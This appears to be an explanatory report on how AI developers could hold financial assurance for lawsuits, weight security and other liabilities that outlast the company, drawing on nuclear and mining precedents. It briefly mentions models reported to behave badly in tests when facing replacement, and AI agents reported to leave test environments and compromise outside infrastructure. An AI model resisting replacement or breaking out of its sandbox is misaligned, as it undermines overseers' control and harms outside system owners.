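# Financial assurance for AI developers' long-term liabilities when companies are sold or fail

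## What financial assurance is and why companies leave costs behind

Financial assurance is money, or a third party's binding promise of money, that a company arranges in advance to cover its obligations in case it later fails to meet them. Governments ask for it from coal mines, hazardous waste sites and other businesses that can leave expensive work behind when they stop operating. It is meant to cover long-term liabilities, which fall due years after the activity that caused them. These include claims for harm and continuing duties, such as treating the water in an old mine or guarding radioactive waste. A newer question is whether developers of frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day, should also hold financial assurance. Most of the evidence on this question comes from older industries.

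One of the plainest cases is a nuclear plant at West Valley, in western New York. From 1966 to 1972 a private company, Nuclear Fuel Services, recovered uranium and plutonium there from used reactor fuel, a process that leaves a highly radioactive liquid. The company shut the plant to modify and enlarge it, but the estimated cost of the work rose from $12 million to $340 million. In 1976 the company left the business, leaving about 600,000 gallons of the liquid in underground tanks. Its agreement with New York State called for a $4 million fund to look after the waste. *Issues Related To The Closing Of The Nuclear Fuel Services* (1977), a study by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, reported that the fund held about $2.9 million and put the likely costs in the hundreds of millions. Control of the site went back to the state, and in 1980 Congress brought in the Department of Energy to clean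 it up. By February 2020 the department had spent about $3.1 billion, and GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (2021) estimated that finishing would cost another $1.4 billion to $10.6 billion. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, the department put the remaining liability at $3.6 billion and expected to finish between 2040 and 2050.

Nuclear Fuel Services did not go bankrupt, and it could leave without breaking its contract, which passed the waste to the state at the end of 1980. The problem was that the fund was too small. Part of the money came from a charge on each cubic foot of waste the company buried, which rose from eight cents to fifteen and raised about $190,000 with interest. When the company built the plant, the federal regulator had no policy on how to decommission one, so nobody had a sound estimate of how much to save. Even the cheapest combination in GAO's 1977 estimates, permanent storage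 on the site plus the least expensive way of retiring the plant, came to about $78 million, or nineteen times the $4 million in the contract. However, about 60% of the fuel came from the government's own reactors, so taxpayers would arguably have owed a share of the bill however much the company had saved.

### Limited liability and costs that come late

A company is a legal person separate from its owners. If it cannot pay its debts, limited liability means that its shareholders lose only what they invested, with rare exceptions. This rule lets people invest in businesses they do not run, and few economists would want to abolish it, but it also means that a failed company's debts may never be paid in full.

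Groups of companies can use the same rule internally by keeping a risky operation in a subsidiary that owns little and holding the profits elsewhere. GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2005) describes businesses that separate their assets from their clean-up obligations in this way, mostly within the law. Clean-ups take so long that owners have plenty of time to rearrange their assets. Moving assets to escape a liability is sometimes illegal, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has trouble detecting such transfers and the Justice Department has trouble winning cases over them.

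Companies are most likely to leave a cost unpaid when it arrives after their income has ended. While a mine is producing, its owner has reason to pay for repairs because it needs permits, lenders and the goodwill of the neighbours. Those reasons disappear once the ore is gone. *A Cautionary Tale Out of West Virginia*, a note in the Texas Law Review, borrows the law professor Bruce Huber's term "negative-value property" for a site like this, which costs more to put right than anyone would pay for it. Huber calls the cost that then falls on the state a "temporal spillover", because it crosses into later years rather than across a boundary in space, as ordinary pollution does. Between 2008 and 2017 the US government spent about $2.9 billion on abandoned hardrock mines (those that yield metals and other non-fuel minerals) and recovered roughly $1 billion from the parties responsible.

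The costs can also continue indefinitely, and no company can be relied on to last that long. At Butte, Montana, a copper pit filled with groundwater after the operators switched off the pumps, and the sulphides in such ore can make water acidic. The former operators agreed to build a treatment plant, but it will have to run for ever unless someone finds a better remedy.

Delay also distorts the choice of remedy. In 1977 GAO reported a comparison of ways to retire a larger reprocessing plant, in South Carolina. Dismantling it at once would cost $33 million. Leaving it standing under guard would cost $4.8 million initially, but a total of $65.7 million after a hundred years of surveillance. An owner who expects to be gone in a few years could save about $28 million upfront by leaving the plant standing, while whoever inherits the site would have to pay about $61 million over the century.

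### The judgment-proof problem

A company may not pay for the harm it causes, and the economist Steven Shavell showed that this prospect also changes how the company behaves beforehand. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell called a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages for which it is liable. Even a rich company is judgment-proof against a large enough harm.

In Shavell's model an injurer chooses how much care to take. Care costs *x* and lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). An accident causes a loss *L*. The best level of care for society as a whole is the one that minimises

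*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*,

the cost of care plus the expected loss. Now suppose that the injurer must pay for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless (the rule of strict liability), but has assets *y* that are smaller than *L*. It can lose only *y*. If it cares about average outcomes and is indifferent to risk, it will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, and so take too little care.

Suppose a firm has $1 billion in assets and its business carries a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. A safety measure that halves that chance is worth $50 million a year to society (0.5% of $10 billion) but only $5 million to the firm (0.5% of $1 billion), because a $1 billion judgment would ruin the firm just as a $10 billion one would. If the measure costs $20 million a year, the firm will not buy it. The firm would need at least $4 billion in assets for the purchase to make financial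 sense.

The same arithmetic applies to whether the firm should operate at all. Without the safety measure, it causes $100 million of expected harm a year and can expect to pay for $10 million of it. If it earns $40 million a year before any accident, its owners can expect a $30 million profit, while society as a whole is $60 million worse off.

Too little care and too little compensation are separate problems, and a rule can fix one without fixing the other. If the accident in the example happens, the victims collect at most 10% of their losses, however careful the firm has been. Suppose the safety measure costs $8 million and the courts treat it as proper care. Under strict liability, the firm would still refuse it, because it saves only $5 million in expected payments. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing, so the measure saves the full $10 million and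 the firm buys it. Shavell proves more generally that negligence can lead firms too poor to pay for the harm to take efficient care. But if the accident happens despite that care, the victims get nothing.

A firm in this position has little reason to buy insurance. Full cover at a fair price would cost $100 million a year, of which $90 million would pay for losses that the firm could otherwise leave to its victims. A law can require the firm to buy full cover so that victims are compensated. If the insurer can observe the firm's precautions, it will charge less for good ones, and the firm will take the right amount of care. But in Shavell's model, a fully insured firm takes no care at all when the insurer cannot observe its precautions, because the insurer pays for any harm.

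Requiring a company to hold assets equal to the whole possible harm may be too strict. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied a rule that bars anyone with assets below a set level from a risky activity. The rule keeps out the parties with the least to lose, who would be the least careful. It also keeps out some whose activity would do more good than harm, so the best minimum in his model is always below the full loss. Shavell also found that such requirements tend to do more harm than good when the people at risk are the firm's own customers, because customers who understand the danger will pay less for a dangerous product. The case for financial assurance is therefore stronger when the victims are strangers to the company.

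The model treats assets as a fixed sum, which needs adjusting for long-term liabilities because a company whose bills arrive in twenty years has some choice over what will be left to pay them. It should treat a firm that has $10 billion today, but will pay $9 billion to its shareholders before the claims come in, as a firm with $1 billion. Financial assurance addresses this gap by securing part of the money while the company still has it. This helps victims directly, but it encourages the company to be careful only if the company has a financial stake in the outcome, for instance because it gets back whatever the claims do not use, or because a guarantor charges it more when it is careless.

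### The parties and the events that test them

In an assurance scheme, a company owes an obligation, and a trustee or guarantor secures the money to meet it. A trustee holds assets that are legally separate from the company's own, while a guarantor, such as a bank or insurer, promises to pay. The choice among these instruments is covered in its own section. A regulator sets the amount and decides when to call on it. The beneficiaries are the people the money protects, including some who may not be born when the company pays in. The backstop is whoever pays once the company's money and its financial assurance run out.

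At West Valley, the beneficiaries included the Seneca Nation, whose territory lies downstream on a creek where its people have traditionally gotten water and food. New York State was the landlord, was a party to the contract and stood to pay for any shortfall, so it seemingly had a strong reason to insist on a bigger fund. Federal taxpayers ended up taking on most of the cost under the 1980 act, which set the state's share of the project at 10%.

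Closure means the end of operations for a mine or plant. For an AI developer, it means the day the company stops operating a model or ceases business. Problems can start well before then. In a sale, a buyer may take the valuable assets and leave the obligations with a seller that no longer has any income, or the whole business may go to an owner too financially weak to meet them. Problems develop more slowly when revenue falls, as the liabilities remain or grow while the money to meet them shrinks. A company that postponed paying into a fund must then do so with less money.

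When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining property, the bankruptcy estate, goes to creditors. A regulator with a clean-up claim has to compete with other creditors for what may be very little. GAO counted more than 231,000 business bankruptcies in the United States in fiscal years 1998 to 2003, and found that nobody knew how many of those businesses had environmental liabilities. The Justice Department pursued 136 bankruptcy cases involving such liabilities in the same period.

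### Why the question arises for AI developers

Friedman (2025) applies the judgment-proof problem to AI in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, arguing that no single developer could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe. To illustrate the scale of harm an AI system might one day help to cause, he cites Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. By Shavell's reasoning, a developer with $25 billion to lose would take into account only a fifth of a loss the size of Katrina. Friedman argues that competition worsens the problem, because a company that moves money and computing power into safety risks falling behind rivals that do not. He proposes making the other frontier companies pay what the responsible one cannot.

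Friedman is concerned with sudden disasters that would overwhelm even a healthy company. A much smaller long-term liability can also be more than a developer can pay, if it falls due after the business has shrunk. Some duties may well last that long. A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, still need to be kept secure after the developer closes, because anyone with a copy can run the model. An AI company's assets are also easier to move than a mine's. A buyer can take the weights and hire the staff, and leave the claims with what remains of the company. There is also little experience of what it costs to wind up a frontier developer responsibly, just as there was with reprocessing plants when New York settled on $4 million.

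Friedman cites no statute that requires AI developers to hold financial assurance, and his own scheme would need a new one. His article is not a survey, so some jurisdiction may already have such a rule. A statute alone would not be enough. In 1980 Congress told the executive branch to require financial assurance from businesses that handle hazardous substances, but GAO found in 2005 that the EPA had still not done so.

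## Deciding which AI liabilities to cover and for how long

A regulator that requires financial assurance has to specify which liabilities the assurance covers. A mine regulator can start from a site and a permit that lists the owner's obligations there. An AI developer leaves behind lawsuits, copies of its models, and promises about how it will treat those models, and a fund can deal with some of these much better than others.

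A fund works best when four conditions hold. The cost is roughly foreseeable, so the regulator can set an amount. The obligation is legally binding, because a fund that stands in for a company pays only what the company would have owed. The obligation has an end date, so the trustee knows how long to hold the money. Money can discharge the obligation, by compensating victims or paying people to do the work. Claims for harm already done, duties that continue after closure, and catastrophic harm differ on all four conditions.

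### Claims for harm already done

The clearest example so far is Bartz v. Anthropic, a copyright class action in which authors sued the company behind the Claude models for downloading and copying pirated books. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The court gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, but several appeals have followed.

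Anyone who knew about the downloads could have foreseen a lawsuit, but not its cost. US law sets damages per work from a minimum of $750 for ordinary infringement to a maximum of $150,000 for wilful infringement. The settlement lists 482,460 works, so total damages could in theory have been anywhere from about $362 million to $72 billion. The parties settled at roughly $3,100 per work. Until the settlement fixed the amount, a regulator setting aside money would have had to guess within a 200-fold range.

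Anthropic is paying the settlement in four instalments. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an analysis of public documents, reports that the company paid $450 million in August 2026. Anthropic owes another $450 million plus interest by September 25, 2027, or within 30 days of a "qualifying funding event", whichever comes first. Until then, the authors in the settlement depend on Anthropic's solvency for 30% of the money. The money already in the settlement fund will never return to the company, so it works much like a trust fund.

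The Bartz settlement leaves many other claims open. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), class members gave up only claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of their works up to August 25, 2025. They can still sue over what the models produce, and authors whose books are not on the settlement's list gave up nothing. Music publishers have their own cases. Concord's complaint covers 21,231 works, for which AllMind calculates maximum damages of $3.18 billion, more than twice the Bartz settlement for less than a twentieth as many works. The law firm Shumaker warns in *AI Related M&A Risks* that a developer remains liable for past practices even after it stops them.

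Other claims concern deaths and injuries. The Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists several suits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that the chatbot encouraged him. OpenAI denies this and attributes any harm to his misuse of the product. In other cases the victim was not the user. One suit concerns a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and then himself, and another comes from the widow of a man who died in a mass shooting at Florida State University. Shavell's case for financial assurance is stronger for victims like these, who were strangers to the company.

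Such claims can also arrive after a developer has withdrawn the model. On October 27, 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI, alleging that its GPT-4o model had advised her to stop taking her epilepsy medication. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) notes that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, the day after she died. If OpenAI had closed on the day it withdrew the model, it would have had no revenue for more than eight months when the suit was filed.

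Defamation is harder to assess because there have been few rulings. In Walters v. OpenAI, a radio host sued after ChatGPT generated text for a journalist falsely stating that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. Other claims could still succeed, but the ruling gives a regulator little basis for requiring a developer to set aside a large sum.

AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, add claims for intrusion into computer systems. A commentary in the National Law Review describes systems from several leading developers that left their test environments in the summer of 2026 and compromised outside infrastructure. Identifying the victims may be easier than deciding who owes them money when one company built the model, another ran the test and a third controlled the software around it. Anthropic warned investors about this uncertainty in its filing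 to sell shares to the public, the Free Press Journal reported in *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

Insurers that specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. These insurers sell cover, so they have an interest in high estimates, and potential liabilities are much larger than likely payments. Still, money can settle almost every claim of this type, at least in law, and courts regularly decide the amount.

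### How long EU law keeps injury claims alive

A fund for claims should last as long as people can bring them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, sets the clearest time limits for AI. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products.

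The European Union's new directive treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Under the directive's explanatory recitals, the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court will presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. National law may not cap the manufacturer's liability.

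The directive covers only some of the claims described above. People, but not companies, can claim compensation under it for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses the property only for work, and the loss of data that has no professional use. A European family with a case like the Wans' could therefore rely on it. Authors with a copyright claim, people with only a damaged reputation, and businesses whose servers an agent had broken into would need other laws, which have their own time limits.

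A victim has three years to sue from when they knew, or reasonably should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The directive also sets an outer limit, called the expiry period, which ends the right to compensation ten years after the manufacturer placed the product on the market, unless the victim has already sued. If the victim could not sue within ten years because a personal injury was slow to emerge, the limit is 25 years. An AI system that misread a medical scan or helped to design a harmful drug could plausibly cause such an injury.

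A substantial modification starts a new expiry period for the modified product. A software update or an AI system's continued learning can count as one if it substantially changes the product's purpose or risks. Smaller updates do not change the original expiry date.

A hypothetical developer first offers a model in the EU on January 1, 2027, releases a substantially modified version on January 1, 2029, and closes on December 31, 2031. Most claims over the original version expire at the start of 2037, and most claims over the modified version expire at the start of 2039. For latent injuries, the dates are 2052 and 2054. The developer therefore needs cover for about seven years after closure for ordinary injuries and 22 years for latent ones. Its trustee would have to keep some money for longer, because a suit filed on the last day remains valid until a court decides it.

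The developer's last substantial release determines these dates, so a company that substantially updates its models every few months will keep postponing the end of its cover. A company that spends its final years running an old model will use up much of the ten years while it still has revenue.

The directive does little for victims if the developer no longer exists. When the liable parties are insolvent or have ceased to exist, member states may, but need not, use an existing compensation scheme for that industry or set up a new one, "preferably not funded by public revenue". The directive also does not require manufacturers to hold insurance or any other financial assurance. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, victims can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. This helps only if that business has money of its own, which a developer's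 local subsidiary may not. Someone who discovers in 2038 that the example developer's model injured them could have a valid claim but nobody to collect from.

### Duties that continue after closure

Some work remains even if nobody sues. When a developer closes, someone must guard its model weights until every copy is destroyed. If customers run the model on their own servers, someone should watch for misuse and respond when researchers report a dangerous flaw. Someone must also keep the records that courts and investigators will need. The cost of these jobs, estimated in the next section, is easier to foresee than the outcome of a lawsuit because it is mostly storage, security and staff time.

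It is often less clear who owes these duties. The EU directive, for instance, can make a manufacturer liable when its failure to supply a safety update makes a product defective, but according to its recitals, the directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates. A law, licence or contract has to require such work before a fund can pay for it.

*Closure and Post-Closure*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires the operator of a US hazardous waste disposal site to submit a written plan with its permit application, before the site opens. The plan lists the monitoring and maintenance the site will need after closure, how often each task will happen and whom to contact. Once the regulator approves the plan, it becomes a condition of the permit. A similar plan for an AI developer could list every location that holds its model weights, name the people with access and specify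 who would destroy the weights and how. Preparing the plan while the company still has its engineers would be much easier than asking a trustee to work it out later.

If only the developer has ever operated a model, closure ends most of the work of looking after it. Once the developer switches off its servers, customers can no longer use the model, so there is nothing left to monitor. Destroying the weights then ends the duty to guard them. This makes AI different from radioactive waste, which cannot be disposed of so easily.

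One reason to delay destruction is to preserve evidence. Under the EU directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. A trustee who had deleted the logs, or perhaps the model itself, could have to pay claims that the company would have defeated. The trustee should therefore keep the records, and possibly a secure copy of the weights, for as long as the relevant claims can arise.

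The other reason is that the developer may have promised to preserve the model. In November 2025, Anthropic pledged in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, along with future models that it uses significantly inside the company. Its reasons were that some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. It also raised the more speculative possibility that models have morally relevant preferences about being retired. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

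The promise lasts for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Anthropic could arrange something longer, but it has committed to nothing after it ceases to exist, and the announcement names no trustee or fund. If Anthropic failed, the promise would end just when financial assurance would normally take over. A fund could pay for preservation after that only if Anthropic or a regulator first extended the commitment and named someone to carry it out.

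A developer can preserve a model's weights without keeping the model available to the public. On January 5, 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first Anthropic model to go through the company's full retirement process, but Anthropic then made an exception to keep it available. The Decoder reported that the company had made no similar commitment for future models, because operating costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it offers. A scheme should therefore specify whether it pays to store a model's weights or to run the model.

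A promise to preserve a model's weights rules out the cheapest way to keep them safe, which is to delete them. Whoever stores the weights after the company is gone must also guard them, possibly for decades. The danger from theft may fall over that time, since stolen weights add little risk once anyone can freely download a model with the same abilities. But nobody can predict when that will happen for a given model, so the trustee needs a way to adjust how long the weights are guarded.

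### A fixed term that the regulator can change

US hazardous waste law offers a possible model. The eCFR's *Post-closure care and use of property* requires owners of landfills and other sites that leave waste in the ground to monitor the site and maintain its containment systems for 30 years after closure is complete. The EPA notes that the permitting authority can shorten or extend this period case by case, for example extending it if contaminated groundwater still threatens people nearby.

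At the end, the owner and a professional engineer certify that the work followed the approved plan, and the regulator can then release the owner from its financial assurance. Some safeguards last longer, such as the note that must permanently remain on the property's deed to warn future buyers that the land has held hazardous waste. The 30 years are thus a standard planning period and do not imply that the waste will be harmless afterward.

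Under the EU directive, a victim loses the right to sue ten or 25 years after a product's release, and no regulator can extend that period if the product turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The waste rules limit how long an owner must keep working on a site after it closes, and that period can change with the site's condition. A closed site no longer earns money, so the owner has to save for all 30 years in advance. An AI developer, by contrast, may be growing quickly when the directive's period starts.

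Guarding weights is more like caring for a waste site than handling a lawsuit, so a term that starts at closure and allows for review would suit it better. There is no particular reason to copy the 30-year figure. A shorter initial term, perhaps ten years, would match the directive's ordinary expiry period, and the regulator could extend it if the weights were still dangerous or end it when the trustee certified their destruction. The fund would need to hold more than the expected cost of the initial term so that it could pay for an extension.

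### Openly released weights have no closure date

All of this assumes that the developer controls the copies. When a developer publishes its weights, anyone can download a copy and run it on their own hardware. The copy works without any connection to the developer, which usually can't turn it off or tell who has it. People can make further copies, retrain the model and remove its safeguards. Existing copies keep working even if the developer deletes the original download. A court could order a recall, but the developer would have no practical way to carry it out.

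A model has no closure date, even if its developer goes out of business, because nobody can inspect every private copy or certify that the last one has gone, however much money is in the fund. A landfill stays where it is, so a regulator can inspect it and write a warning on the deed.

A developer's legal responsibility for a model may end long before people stop using it. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside commercial activity. According to the recitals, the exemption does not cover software supplied for a price or, with limited exceptions for how the data is used, in exchange for personal data. Courts may have to decide which published weights qualify, especially if their licence restricts use. A business that builds an exempt model into its own product can be liable for the model's defects, and anyone who substantially modifies a product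 and then markets it counts as its manufacturer. Victims may therefore be able to sue someone other than the original developer, although a person who misuses a private copy is unlikely to have much money.

A fund could still pay for limited work, such as publishing warnings, helping hosting sites remove dangerous versions of the model, and telling likely targets about newly discovered misuse. The regulator would have to choose how long to fund this work, because nothing about the model itself would set an end date. The work would reduce the harm without removing its source, so the problem is best considered before release.

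### Catastrophic harm

Developers acknowledge the possibility of catastrophic harm. Anthropic's filing refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the filing's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover such an incident. Companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence that Anthropic does not expect to be able to buy full cover.

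In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare frontier AI with nuclear power, where an accident could also cause more harm than any industry could pay for. They note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to take adequate security measures, and argue that AI companies should likewise be liable for misuse of their systems. The comparison is less useful for estimating costs, because a reactor has a known location and fuel inventory. A model could contribute to a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an infrastructure failure, and the losses from each would be very different.

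A catastrophe fails most of the tests for a dedicated fund. People can foresee it in general terms but have no reliable way to price it. Legal responsibility would be hard to establish if criminals had used a stolen or modified model. The risk continues for as long as someone can run the model, and money could compensate only some of the losses. A fund as large as the Bartz settlement would cover only 1.2% of the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Losses on this scale need arrangements that draw on more than one company, and a later section examines these arrangements.

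### Which liabilities suit a dedicated fund

A developer's continuing duties for model weights it still controls are the best candidates for financial assurance. Their cost is fairly predictable, money can pay for all the work, and destroying the weights can end most of it. Their main weakness is legal, and a regulator can fix it by requiring a closure plan. Claims vary more in how well they suit assurance, because a settlement is a known amount while future lawsuits could exceed any reasonable reserve.

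| Liability | Length of cover | Role for a dedicated fund |
|---|---|---|
| Settlements and judgments | Until the company has paid in full | Hold the unpaid amount |
| Injury claims under the EU directive | 10 years from the last substantial release, 25 for latent injuries, plus time to finish pending cases | Hold an estimate of likely claims, with insurance or a guarantee above it |
| Copyright, defamation and intrusion claims | The limits in each applicable law | Hold an estimate where past cases support one |
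| Guarding or destroying weights | Until certified destruction, or a term open to review | Pay the full cost |
| Keeping records | As long as related claims can arise | Pay the full cost |
| Preserving retired models | Whatever term the developer promises | Pay only if the promise outlasts the company |
| Openly released weights | A term that the regulator chooses | Pay for warnings and incident response |
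| Catastrophic harm | No clear end | At most, pay a small first share |

The money for continuing duties should be kept in a separate account from the money for claims. Otherwise, a single large judgment could empty the fund and leave nobody to guard the weights. Separate accounts would leave victims less money to collect immediately after a failure, but the trustee could keep paying for the work that prevents further harm. Once the trustee had certified that the weights were destroyed and no longer needed the records, the regulator could put the money left in the duties account toward unpaid claims and return the rest to the company.

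## Working out how much money is needed

A developer needs a target amount for each of its two accounts, one for continuing duties and one for claims. The usual method is to list the tasks, price each one, add a contingency for surprises, and convert the future payments to their value today. The company or its regulator then repeats the estimate at fixed intervals, because the first is unlikely to be right. Mine and reactor operators have used this method for decades, and many of their estimates have turned out far too low.

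### Listing and pricing the tasks

The Government of British Columbia expects a mine's estimate to include restoring the site, protecting water quality, staffing, maintenance, monitoring and reporting. An AI developer's estimate would cover guarding the weights, keeping records, and costs that are easy to forget, such as replying to court orders and paying the trustee's fees. Leaving out a task is usually worse than mispricing it, because an omitted task gets no money.

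The estimate should be based on what each task would cost an outside party, because an outside party will probably have to do it. The Minnesota Department of Natural Resources' *Financial Assurance Review and Evaluation for the NorthMet Mining Project* (2016), which consultants wrote for the state, describes a similar rule for mining. Every year a mining company must calculate what the clean-up would cost if it stopped operating in the coming year and the state had to hire a contractor. An AI developer that already has secure servers and a security team can guard its weights cheaply, but a trustee would have to rent the servers and recruit the team.

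After one mine failure, South Dakota's regulators recommended a contingency of at least 25%, which could be reduced later if experience justified it. The right percentage depends on the task. According to the Minnesota study, ordinary engineering contingencies suit predictable jobs, such as moving earth, but are too small for treating polluted water over many decades. By the same reasoning, storing records needs a smaller margin than defending lawsuits.

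### Turning yearly costs into a fund

The example developer is an invented company with two kinds of cost after it closes. Its continuing duties cost $40 million a year for 30 years, which is $32 million of priced work plus a 25% contingency. The term is long because the company has promised to preserve its retired models. Its claims cost $100 million a year for 15 years. Fifteen years is long enough for the EU's ordinary ten-year limit to pass and for courts to finish most late cases, but not for the slowest injuries to emerge. Both figures are in constant prices, which leave out general inflation.

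The fund can start with less than the $2.7 billion it will eventually pay out, because the money earns a return while it waits. If the fund pays *C* a year for *n* years, starting one year after closure, and earns a real return *r* (the return after inflation), the amount it needs at closure is the present value:

*PV* = *C*(1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)) / *r*.

If the payments never end, the fund can spend only its return each year, and the formula becomes

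*PV* = *C* / *r*.

| Cost | Fund needed at a 2% real return | Fund needed at a 5% real return |
|---|---|---|
| Duties, $40 million a year for 30 years | $0.90 billion | $0.61 billion |
| Claims, $100 million a year for 15 years | $1.28 billion | $1.04 billion |
| Total | $2.18 billion | $1.65 billion |
| Duties alone, if they never end | $2.00 billion | $0.80 billion |

The assumed rate of return changes the total by about half a billion dollars, so a company that wants a small target has an incentive to argue for a high rate. If the developer set aside $1.65 billion assuming a 5% return and the fund earned 2%, the claims account would run out in its twelfth year and the duties account in its nineteenth. More than a decade of guarding would then remain to be paid for, and the company would no longer exist to cover the shortfall.

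The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits this kind of optimism. Its *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* lets reactor owners assume a real return of at most 2% a year, unless the authority that sets their electricity rates has approved a higher one. Assuming a low return ties up money the company could use elsewhere, but the trustee can give back a surplus, while there may be nobody left to cover a shortfall. At 2%, the example developer's target is about $2.2 billion.

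Duties with no end date are the most sensitive to the discount rate. A Montana official who dealt with failed mines suggested treating perpetual work as if it lasted 100 years. For the example developer's duties, this would require $1.72 billion at 2%, or 86% of the sum needed to fund them forever.

### The nuclear minimum

The NRC requires money for decommissioning, which means retiring a reactor and cleaning up its radioactivity, before it has a detailed plan, and it sets the minimum by formula. In January 1986 dollars, the minimum for a pressurised-water reactor with a thermal power of 3,400 megawatts or more is $105 million. For a smaller one, it is $(75 + 0.0088*P*) million, where *P* is the reactor's thermal power in megawatts. For a boiling-water reactor, the other common type, the corresponding figures are $135 million and $(104 + 0.009*P*) million. Reactors below 1,200 megawatts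 use the figure for 1,200.

Every year the owner brings this amount up to date by multiplying it by at least

0.65*L* + 0.13*E* + 0.22*B*,

where *L*, *E* and *B* show how many times the costs of labour, energy and burying radioactive waste have multiplied since 1986. The weights are each item's share of the original cost. Short and Toyooka (2025), in *Report on Waste Burial Charges*, supply the burial factors, which depend on where a plant can send its waste.

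Short and Toyooka calculate the NRC's minimum for a large boiling-water reactor in the Midwest. By 2024, labour cost 3.34 times as much as in 1986, energy 3.444 times and burial 11.658 times. Together these give a multiplier of 5.18, which raises the minimum from $135 million to $700 million. Burial has grown from 22% of the cost in 1986 to about half. If the NRC had escalated all costs at the labour rate, the minimum would be only $451 million.

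An AI fund could face a similar problem if the cost of security staff or specialised computing rose much faster than other prices. If the cost of the example developer's duties rose just 1% a year faster than general inflation, the duties account would need $1.03 billion instead of $0.90 billion. Costs can also fall. Between 2022 and 2024, burial became 5% to 10% cheaper for the group that includes most US reactors, but about 32% more expensive at a site in Washington State.

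The formula adjusts the original studies' cost estimates for rising prices, but it doesn't cover tasks that those studies left out. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1988) found that the NRC had not counted the cost of shipping spent fuel or demolishing non-radioactive buildings. The NRC (2012) acknowledged that the formula also omitted property taxes and the clean-up of contaminated soil.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2012) compared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's formula for decommissioning costs with detailed estimates for 12 reactors. The formula gave 84% to 103% of the detailed estimate for seven reactors, but only 57% to 76% for the other five. The lowest percentage was for Indian Point 3 in New York. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, the formula gave $474.2 million for that reactor, while the owner estimated $836.45 million.

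Part of this gap exists because the NRC's formula is meant to cover less work than the detailed estimates do. Callan's *Nuclear Decommissioning Trusts*, a study by an investment consultancy, put the detailed estimates for 2020 at over $85 billion in total, against $44 billion under the formula. Callan assumed that 60% to 70% of the detailed estimates was for work the formula is meant to cover, and concluded that the two were roughly in line. But on those numbers, the formula would still be about 14% to 26% too low for that work.

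The NRC reviewed the formula after GAO's audit and left it unchanged. It regards the result as a minimum that secures the "bulk" of the money early, and requires a new estimate about five years before a planned shutdown. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that in July 2026 the NRC proposed letting some new reactors use an estimate based on their own design, because the formula was built for large plants and could require too much money from small ones. A single formula for AI developers could likewise require too much from a company with one model if it treated that company like one with fifty.

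### How mine bonds compare with the bills

Summitville, a gold mine in Colorado, had one of the largest known shortfalls. Its first bond was about $1.3 million, for grading, clay caps and replanting. State law at the time did not let regulators require a bond for water treatment, and the regulators accepted that the ore would not produce acid. The ore did produce acid, and the pad where the company extracted gold with cyanide leaked. The state raised the bond, but released $2.5 million of it in November 1992 after the company finished some of the work. The company filed for bankruptcy the next month, leaving a bond of $4.7 million. The public has since spent about $210 million, roughly 45 times the remaining bond.

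Other mines in the Minnesota study had smaller gaps. At Beal Mountain in Montana, the bond was $6.3 million. The authorities had spent $14 million to $15 million by the time of the study and expected to need another $39 million. At the Zortman and Landusky mines, also in Montana, a bond paid $731,321 a year for water treatment, with no adjustment for inflation. The actual cost exceeded this by $0.3 million to $2.1 million every year from 2004 to 2015.

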